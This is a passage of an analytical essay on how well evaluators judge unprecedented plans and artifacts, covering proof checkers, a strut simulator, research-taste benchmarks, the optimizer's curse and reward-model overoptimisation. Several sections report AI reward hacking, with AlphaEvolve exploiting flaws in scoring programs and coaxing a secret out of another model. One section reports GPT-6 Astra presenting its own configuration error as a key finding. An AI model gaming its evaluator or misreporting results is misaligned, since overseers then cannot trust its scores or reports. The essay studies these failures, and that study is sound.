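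This also limits which artifacts Lean can judge with little effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on open Erdős problems, describes an 18-page paper that could cite a deep theorem, while the Lean version had to derive it from first principles. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues used a prose verifier instead, partly because little of the literature had been formalised. Since then, AI systems have written formal proofs on a scale that people never attempted, so the labour of proving is much less of an obstacle. Reading the definitions is now a larger share of the remaining work, and a new theory will need the most definitions because no library contains its concepts.

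The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is an extreme case. The theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. Its statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library, including about 5,600 lines of definitions that fix its meaning. The Xena post reported in November 2026 that its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. The post treats the proof's existence as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition of one of these groups would probably leave the list incomplete, which would make the theorem false, and no proof would compile. That reasoning works for a complete list of objects that mathematicians already know well. It is much weaker for a theorem about something newly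 defined, where an error in the definition might only make the theorem easier to prove.

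## Can a familiar standard be applied when nothing settles the verdict quickly?

Once people agree on the definitions, a proof checker can verify a proof within hours. Nobody has such a program for business strategies or research proposals, and the programs that engineers use to assess designs are less dependable. Standards such as "will it work?" and "is it worth doing?" are familiar, but the answers depend on what happens after somebody builds the design or runs the study, so any verdict given beforehand is a forecast.

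### A strut outside the simulator's range

Suppose a company makes aluminium struts and uses a simple simulator to predict how much load each one can bear. The simulator multiplies the strength of the metal by the area of the strut's cross-section:

crushing load = strength × area

The metal withstands 250 newtons per square millimetre. A solid round strut 20 mm thick has a cross-section of about 314 mm², so the predicted load is about 78,500 newtons, the weight of eight tonnes. The company has crushed hundreds of struts, all 10 cm long, and the predictions were accurate every time.

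An AI system now proposes a strut of the same thickness that is a metre long and has to carry 20,000 newtons. The simulator still predicts 78,500, because length doesn't appear in its formula. But long, thin struts fail by bending sideways, which happens at a load that Leonhard Euler worked out in the eighteenth century:

buckling load = π² · E · I / L²

Here E is the stiffness of the metal (70,000 newtons per square millimetre), I depends on the shape of the cross-section (about 7,850 mm⁴ for this strut), and L is the length. The formula assumes the ends are free to pivot. At 10 cm the buckling load is about 543,000 newtons, so a strut that short would crush long before it buckled. At one metre the buckling load is about 5,400 newtons, roughly a quarter of what the strut has to carry.

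Everybody understood the criterion, whether the strut holds 20,000 newtons, and it stayed the same throughout. An evaluator that relied on the simulator would still approve the design and report that it was nearly four times as strong as necessary. The hundreds of successful tests couldn't have exposed the error, because every test used the same length. This is covariate shift in the simulator, and understanding the criterion better would not correct it.

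Engineers would catch this mistake, since buckling is in standard textbooks. With an unprecedented design, the simulator might omit an effect that nobody has described. A second simulator helps only if it includes that effect. Such gaps matter even when someone proposes a single design in good faith, before any search for high scores exploits them.

A load test would settle the matter in an afternoon, though it wouldn't reveal whether the strut will survive thirty years of sea air.

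### Choosing between research proposals

Many plans have no simulator, so a judge has to forecast by reading and thinking. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models do this with AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write 135 proposals answering 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks after release.

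Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in pairs, and could revise their scores after discussing disagreements. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher scored higher.

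The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Guessing on only 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance, and the other 18 models did no better than guessing might. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored near chance.

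One cause of the failures is that models used the wrong standard. People and models were both instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. Models still focused on this when both proposals answered the same question, and it appeared to drive 42% of their verdicts, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs with the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

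Eighteen pairs are too few to support much, but a score well below chance is more informative than one near chance. A judge that lacks insight will be right about half the time, while one that is usually wrong is probably applying some standard consistently. Here that standard seems to have been "does this answer the question?", which models meet constantly in training, rather than the one they had been asked to use. This kind of fault may be easy to correct once someone notices it, as it was here.

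Models were also sensitive to irrelevant details. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model assigned to its choice by up to 25 points. When the researchers added examples of earlier ratings, some models based their predictions on which techniques particular raters liked, which raises their scores without improving their judgment of research.

### What the experts' labels are worth

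Nobody carried out the projects in TASTE's 92 pairs, so TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers. A model that perfectly predicted which project in each pair would succeed might still get a mediocre score.

How much that matters depends on how well the experts agree. In their first, independent ratings, they agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement across all judgments was 49%. It rose only where a researcher was strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and those cases made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least two points between the scores raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to experts on the pairs where one of them was surest, after both had discussed the proposals with a colleague, whereas the models judged alone.

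The filtering is reasonable, because a label that other experts contradict half the time is little use for evaluating a model. But it removes the proposals whose value is hardest to see in advance, probably including a large share of the most original ones. TASTE is therefore a fairly easy test of judging unprecedented plans, so the models' low scores are stronger evidence that they judge such plans poorly.

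The recorded discussions also show why the experts disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to other models. In 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Misreading accounted for 17%, and ignorance of earlier work for 9%. Most of these are disagreements about how to apply a shared standard, as the optimistic argument implies. The exception is the 21% that came from different weightings. Mathematicians rarely dispute what it means for a step to follow, but "worth doing" combines several standards, so two competent people can agree on every fact about a proposal and still rank it differently.

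### Ratings before and after the work

A better test of these forecasts is to carry out the ideas and evaluate them again. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this over two studies of ideas for research on language models. For the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they recruited more than 100 researchers to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones, though slightly less feasible.

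For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. This erased the AI ideas' earlier lead, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of the measures.

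Random assignment makes this strong evidence, because the researchers couldn't reserve their effort for ideas they liked. The first reviewers were specialists using the ordinary standards of their field, and they still rated the AI ideas higher than the finished work justified. The drop in novelty ratings is curious, because an experiment can't make an idea less new. Perhaps reviewers can see more clearly from a finished paper what an idea is and how close it is to earlier work. The models that generated these ideas are old now, so we can learn little from the result about the quality of AI ideas in 2026, but more about reviewers' ability to forecast from a written proposal, which has presumably not changed much.

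Experimental results can also serve directly as labels. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. On pairs about language processing, human experts were right 48.9% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on about 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper search tool was right 64.4% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model without that training, did no better than guessing.

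Unlike TASTE, this result supports the optimists by showing that a model can learn to forecast results better than experts do if it has thousands of past results to learn from. But the trained model's accuracy was 77% on the full set of published ideas and only 63.6% on a separate set of unpublished ones. The two sets may differ in other ways, but the drop is consistent with part of the model's skill depending on resemblance to earlier work.

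Other researchers have looked for labels that need neither experts nor new experiments. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people's broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches.

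These two proxies are sensible for ordinary research but close to useless for an unprecedented proposal, because both reward a model for predicting what other people will do or admire. If a model had proposed an excellent experiment that no human group thought of, *IdeaTaste* would have counted it as a mismatch.

### New evidence and internal coherence

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of judgment, both of which are at work in these studies. A judge can test an idea against new evidence from outside or rely on discernment, the sense of whether ideas fit together. Most human progress needs both, but natural selection uses only outside evidence, since variants are kept according to whether they survive, with no understanding involved, and mathematicians working without proof software use only discernment.

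Byrnes distinguishes evidence from discernment to reject Pope's reassuring idea that the amount of new data a system gathers will limit its progress. If Pope were right, outsiders could track an AI system's knowledge by counting its experiments. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, and in his own field, neuroscience, Byrnes often finds what he needs in papers that other people published but analysed poorly.

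Hundreds more tests on 10 cm struts, for example, would have added data without improving the simulator. Somebody had to suspect that length mattered before anyone could design a useful test, and that suspicion could only come from thinking about how struts fail.

Byrnes also imagines a cynic who says that fields with no equivalent of Lean are in a terrible state, that human discernment hardly works, and that apparent progress comes from bankruptcies and lost battles. Byrnes thinks the cynic is partly right but goes much too far. The studies of research proposals support the cynic more than Byrnes might like. Experts judging from text alone agreed with one another barely more often than chance, and did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods would win. But they were judging finished proposals once, in a short sitting, whereas Byrnes's claim is mainly about people who use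 discernment to decide what to measure next and can correct themselves.

### Shortening the wait

The optimists' best reply is that a judge seldom has to predict a plan's full outcome in advance. People can run a small experiment first, divide a large question into parts that they can answer sooner, or have an AI critic look for faults. If a model is good at these tasks, it may not matter much that it forecasts badly by reasoning alone.

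The evidence on experiments is impressive. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model uses the result to decide what to try next. It has to stop after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Every model works with the same coding agent, so differences in score come from how the models choose and interpret experiments.

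Sherburn compared 20 models with the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ahead, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much experimental computing as the expert to reach the same score. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the human baseline. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the expert. Anthropic's agents have used short cycles of this kind on measurable alignment failures in small models. An agent proposes a fix, trains a model for about half an hour on one chip, checks the benchmark and tries again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

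Feedback is the obvious explanation for the large contrast between TASTE and *TasteVal*, but it may not account for all of it, because the two used different models and different kinds of research. In TASTE, a model reads two proposals and chooses between them without feedback. In *TasteVal*, a bad guess uses a few hours of computing but gives the model more information.

But *TasteVal* supplies the research problem, and choosing one is a separate skill. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested models in political economy and found that the newest ones designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. This makes sense if models do well where a plan's faults show up on inspection or in the first results. The value of a question may not be clear for years, and by then it depends partly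 on what other people made of the answer.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, reaches a similar division of labour for safety research. AI systems can take over tasks that yield a number anyone can check, even if people don't trust the system that did the work. People still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers the question in the title with "No" on early evidence, so success on fixed problems doesn't yet add up to the whole job.

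### Reading the results

An experiment shortens the wait for a verdict only if the judge interprets it correctly. Epoch AI has tested AI models on its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

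A person could have checked in a few minutes whether the runs had hit the limit. The evidence was already there, and the criterion, that a fault in the equipment is not a discovery, was about as familiar as any in science. The mistake therefore can't be blamed on a slow verdict or on novelty. It also shows how an experiment can make matters worse, because a wrong forecast is more persuasive when it comes with a measurement.

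GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements in that round. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment. Although Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart too crowded to read easily. However, Epoch had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

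In the next round, which used six newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

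The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A system that ranks its own plan above a superior one has no reason to keep looking. This preference may explain why models settled for first attempts, though Hong's results don't establish that. Earlier studies found that models checking mathematics favor their own kind of reasoning, but this does less harm there because an outside checker can overrule them. Epoch could detect the models' preference for their own output only because its staff had done the same tasks and could say which version was better.

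### Smaller questions and outside critics

Dividing a plan into parts helps most when some of the parts are quick to test. Suppose a plan succeeds only if five independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding. The plan's chance of success is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Suppose also that the planners can test two of the assumptions in a week, without waiting for the plan to finish. There is a 19% chance that at least one fails, in which case they can stop and avoid the remaining work. If both hold, the plan's chance of success rises to 0.9³, or about 73%.

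Small errors compound in the same arithmetic. If the judge was slightly too optimistic and each assumption really has an 85% chance, the plan's chance of success is about 44%, not 59%. A list of parts can also omit the one that matters. If someone divided the strut's safety into the strength of the metal, the width of the strut and the quality of the casting, the strut could pass tests of all three and still buckle.

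Critics, human or AI, can help with many ordinary mistakes. In about a third of the disagreements between TASTE's researchers, somebody had misread the proposal, both had found the text confusing, or one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A critic who points to the misread sentence or the missing paper gives the others something to check. The staged checks in QED, which improved the marking of proofs, worked in much the same way. But when two people predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run, a critic can only add another prediction.

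People could still trust such forecasts if the critic had a good record, but building a record takes a long time when verdicts are slow. It takes nearly 200 settled comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing a judge who picks the better of two projects 60% of the time from one who tosses a coin. A team that marks olympiad proofs can collect those in an afternoon, but a laboratory that completes ten pairs of projects a year needs almost two decades and will have replaced the model many times before then.

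Researchers can build the record faster on short projects and hope it carries over to long ones. This is probably the best option for many plans, and the results on predicting experiments suggest that some of the skill transfers. It works least well when the long project depends on something short ones never involve. frmsaul gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Researchers can test it on every model they have, but those are all the kind of model they already know it works on.

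## Does searching for high scores find the evaluator's mistakes?

In the tests described so far, researchers gave an evaluator a set of artifacts and counted its mistakes. An AI system that invents things instead produces many candidates, keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, and often starts again from that one. The evaluator's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the winner, because a candidate can get the highest score by being good or by being overrated.

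### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of the three will be about 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that much. With 100 worthless projects, the highest estimate averages about 2.5, and with 1,000, about 3.2.

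Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* and showed that the disappointment can be substantial. It shrinks when the projects' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated figures in 2007, but this pattern remained.

The same reasoning applies when artifacts differ in value. Suppose that

score = value + error

and that value and error are independent, follow the normal bell curve and average zero. Then

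expected value given the score = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value.

Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's error has a standard deviation of 1 for familiar artifacts and 2 for new ones, which the evaluator understands less well. An artifact that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 3 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.5 if it is familiar, but 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6 if it is new.

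High scores are also more common among the new artifacts, because their scores are more spread out. About 9% of them score above 3, compared with 1.7% of the familiar ones. If a search covers equal numbers of each, new artifacts make up about 84% of those scoring above 3 and about 98% of those scoring above 5. So a search for high scores tends to select the artifacts that the evaluator evaluates least reliably, even if nobody asked for novelty.

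Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to adjust the estimates before comparing them. Here that means multiplying each score by the fraction in the formula. A new artifact then has to score 7.5 to match a familiar one that scores 3. The adjustment can also change which artifact ranks higher. A new one scoring 4 has an expected value of 0.8, so it ranks below a familiar one scoring 2, which has an expected value of 1.

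These figures assume that new artifacts are as good as familiar ones on average and vary as much in true value. If new artifacts are more often very good or very bad, so that their true values also have a standard deviation of 2, a score of 3 again implies an expected value of 1.5. If they vary no more than familiar ones but are worse on average, the same score implies less than 0.6. The adjustment also requires knowing how large the evaluator's errors are on new artifacts, which is hard to measure when few of them have known verdicts.

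### When a higher score means a worse artifact

With errors of this kind, a higher score always means a higher expected value among artifacts of the same type. Searching harder therefore still helps, although the expected value rises less than the score does. If the evaluator has a rare flaw, searching harder may no longer help.

This example includes only the familiar artifacts and assumes that each one, whatever its value, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a bug that gives it a score of 10. The table shows the average result when a search keeps the highest-scoring artifact.

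| Artifacts searched | Chance of including a bug | Average top score | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The score keeps rising, but the true value rises and then falls back to where it started. Someone who tested this evaluator on 100 random artifacts would have a 90% chance of never encountering the bug.

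This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses four forms of it, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart is the optimizer's curse, in which choosing by a noisy score means choosing partly for noise. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores, even at lengths far beyond any in that data. In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal merely share a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system under evaluation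 manipulates the measure.

Of these, only extremal Goodhart by definition requires unfamiliar artifacts. Noise affects the scores of ordinary artifacts too, and padding can fool a judge of ordinary essays. An adversary may find unfamiliar inputs useful but doesn't always need them. Keeping to familiar artifacts would remove only part of the problem. That part may be the worst, though, because Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart was the main reason true quality fell in their experiments.

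### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a developer can optimise against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to rate every output would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, used the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a language model against the proxies.

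They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers the proxy scores highly. The researchers measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's with a statistical distance called KL divergence. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000 and 10 when n is 60,000. With d as its square root, the gold scores closely followed two curves:

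best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. In the best-of-n curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The proxy score kept rising well past the gold score's peak, so a developer watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

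Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more real improvement. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The language model's size mattered less than the researchers expected. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

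These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems. The experiments also do not measure any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Correcting for a known bias towards long answers did not eliminate the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

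Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the average gain in true score can be no more than about

σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further searching adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. Collecting more data helps, but very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

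Their experiments support this slow growth. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score it reached, and a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. A straight line in M explained only 57%. Growth remained slow when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

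The mathematical model treats the values of different answers as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. An evaluator that has learned a general standard, such as whether each step of a proof follows, should be able to beat the model's limit. However, the proxies in the experiments generalized to new prompts, and their best results still improved at the slow rate.

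More capable models don't reliably solve the problem, because capability can improve both the evaluator and the system exploiting its mistakes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier findings that larger reward models lead to better true scores, and that more capable agents often exploit faulty rewards, earning higher proxy scores but lower true ones. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models exploited the reward less and a better-designed reward reduced exploitation further, but even a 32-billion-parameter model trained with the better reward still showed some exploitation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), notes that a judge with stronger reasoning is not necessarily harder to exploit.

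### Retraining the judge

Developers often respond by collecting new ratings of the model's latest outputs and retraining the reward model on them. This helps because optimisation moves the outputs away from the examples the reward model learned from. Raters can also mark down any behaviour that earns undeserved high scores. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Once a model starts to apologise in every answer, raters can prefer answers without apologies, and the next reward model can learn from those preferences. The paper proposes a faster alternative, in which the reward model adapts continually using information from the language model's internal activity.

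Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate how much retraining the reward model helps. Splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β × d × log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69βd, but the eleventh adds less than 0.1βd. Retraining does not fix the part of the problem caused by ordinary noise. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* cites research showing that repeated rounds of RLHF can lead to a collapse in alignment.

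The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same, which requires each new reward model to be as good on the latest outputs as the first was on the early ones. That is reasonable if the outputs are chatty emails and the raters can see the excessive apologies. But if the outputs are designs that the raters can't follow, new ratings may teach the reward model the raters' mistakes.

### AlphaEvolve and its scoring programs

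Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a good test of whether a hand-written scoring program is safer than a learned judge. A language model writes variations on a set of programs, a scoring program runs and scores each one, and the best become the starting point for the next round. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), a team that tried it on 67 mathematical problems slightly improved on the best known results in 23 and matched them in 36.

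The team's report, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), also describes a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. In the first problem they tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the scoring program estimated certain areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve always eventually found a highly irregular function that exploited the estimation method and received an impossibly high score. As a simpler example, if a program measures a curve's height only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a curve that is zero everywhere except for narrow spikes at those points will appear to have a large area beneath it. Georgiev and colleagues recommend allowing only step functions with fixed step sizes, which cannot contain such narrow spikes.

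Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can contain, given the share of all possible links that it has. A triangle is a group of three points all linked to one another. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks, and the scoring program plotted the links and triangles in each as a point on a graph. It then joined the points with straight lines and gave better scores for a smaller area under those lines.

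A network with half of all possible links need not contain any triangles, while one with two thirds of them must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. A straight line between those two points gives 11.1% at the halfway point, but the true minimum there is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines between them fell as far below the true curve as possible, and its score was better than that of the best possible answer.

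The scoring program was correct about each individual network, but it relied on a wrong assumption about the networks in between. The search made the resulting error large, though it would have been small for points chosen at random.

Georgiev and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on a game in which it had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay a fee to question a cheap language model that knew the function but had been told not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve found phrasings that sometimes made the model mention the function, and the best programs then specialised in getting it to do so quickly. The researchers stopped the leak by restricting the model to "yes" and "no", but it still often answered incorrectly.

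None of this requires an intention to cheat. Programs that happened to exploit a flaw scored higher, so AlphaEvolve kept them and built on them. (A system that recognises a loophole and uses it anyway raises a different question, about whether its judgment governs its actions.)

The researchers could spot the false scores because they knew what was possible. For example, the mathematician Alexander Razborov had already proved the exact answer to the triangle problem. On an open problem, a false score slightly better than the record would look like a real discovery, so someone has to check the result by a stricter method. For one problem, the team had both a fast scoring program that used rounded decimals and a slower one that used exact fractions.

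An accurate score can also mislead. For a problem about covering a square grid with tiles, the team scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found a program that produced the best tilings for those grids but gave inconsistent results on others. In a problem about sums and products, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the apparent limit for numbers around a billion. The researchers concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the sets and would disappear for much larger ones.

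Sometimes the researchers' expectations were wrong. In a problem about polynomials, they expected AlphaEvolve to confirm what they believed was the exact answer. When the search kept falling short, they realized they had overlooked the effect of one of the problem's conditions. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities. A surprising score is therefore a reason to check both the scoring program and the expected answer.

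### Assuming the worst

The repaired scoring program for the triangle problem follows Millidge's advice to assume the worst when in doubt. The team knew that the true minimum never falls as links are added and never rises more than three times as fast as the share of links. The new program used those facts to credit AlphaEvolve only with what its networks guaranteed. Given only the two networks from the example above, it would estimate the minimum at the halfway mark as 22.2%, nearly twice the true figure. AlphaEvolve could improve its score only by finding good networks in between, and it converged on the correct answer.

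Caution worked here because a mathematical fact limited how wrong the score could be, and because AlphaEvolve could reduce the uncertainty by supplying more evidence. A learned evaluator has no such guarantee, so caution works only if the evaluator's uncertainty is high where it is likely to be wrong. The strut simulator approved a metre-long strut that would have buckled, which shows that an evaluator can be badly wrong with no sign of uncertainty.

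Researchers measure a model's calibration to test whether its confidence can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues, for example, sort a reward model's verdicts into five bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are right. But good calibration on a random sample, like good accuracy, does not prevent a search from finding cases where the evaluator is confident and wrong.

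In the earlier example with familiar and new artifacts, suppose the evaluator recognises 90% of the new artifacts as new and sets them aside, but mistakes the other 10% for familiar ones. Among the artifacts that remain, these unrecognised ones make up about 35% of those that score above 3 and about 86% of those that score above 5. A detector that misses one new artifact in ten therefore protects fairly well against a light search but very little against a hard one.

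One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles, or other kinds of pessimistic scoring, reduced overoptimisation. According to the title of one of those studies, ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. They can't help when every model has learned the same error, because the models then agree. Aouad and colleagues also cite a proof that pessimistic scoring can succeed where ordinary scoring fails, which supports Millidge. But the proof depends on a coverage condition, which roughly means that the training data must include artifacts like the good ones the system might produce, and unprecedented artifacts are the least likely to meet that condition.

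Caution is also a bigger drawback than Millidge suggests when the search is meant to find something new. In the same example, a cautious evaluator would require a new artifact to score 7.5 before treating it like a familiar one that scores 3. A new artifact whose true value is 3, which is better than all but about one in 740, would reach 7.5 only about 1% of the time, while an equally good familiar artifact would reach 3 half the time. A chatbot loses little by declining an odd request, but a laboratory that rejects 99% of its best new ideas loses most of the benefit of searching. It can recover some of those ideas by testing promising candidates instead of rejecting them, provided that the tests are safe and don't take too long.

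Millidge concedes that optimising a model directly against a reward model can expose the reward model's weak points if the optimised model is unconstrained and much more powerful. In 2024 he described this difference in power as typical of the systems then in use. The usual constraint is a penalty for moving too far from the original model's outputs. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping the optimisation early, and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

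Stopping the search early is useful, but the developer needs an independent measure of quality to know when to stop, because the proxy score doesn't show when quality peaks. Stopping early also limits how inventive the system can be. A best-of-1,000 search, for example, can only choose something that the original model would write within 1,000 attempts.

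## Do "harm" and "welfare" have settled answers for unprecedented options?

An evaluator could know everything an option will do and still not know whether to call it harmful. Suppose a laboratory develops a drug for use in surgery. Patients who take it feel all the pain of the operation, but they remember none of it and have no after-effects. If the drug did damage the liver, and an evaluator approved it because it overlooked the damage, the evaluator would have misapplied the concept of harm, and better information would correct the mistake. But more information might not tell it whether pain that nobody remembers counts as harm, because the concept may have no settled answer for this case.

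When a judgment about "harm" or "welfare" seems wrong, it is often hard to tell whether someone misapplied the concept or the concept has no settled answer for that case. Judgments about whether a strut will carry its load don't have this problem, because it either will or won't, so any mistake is a misapplication. But two people who agree about every effect of a new drug may still disagree about whether to allow it. That suggests the concept is unsettled, but one of them could be wrong, and philosophers have never agreed on whether moral questions have answers that don't depend on what people think.

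### Goals stated in outdated terms

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) formalizes the problem. An ontology here is the set of things and states in a system's model of the world. If the system replaces its model with a better one, its goal may refer to things that the new model leaves out. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

His example is a system that understands only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The system then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. The region is as warm as before, but the system can't tell how well it is meeting its goal until something translates that goal into the new terms.

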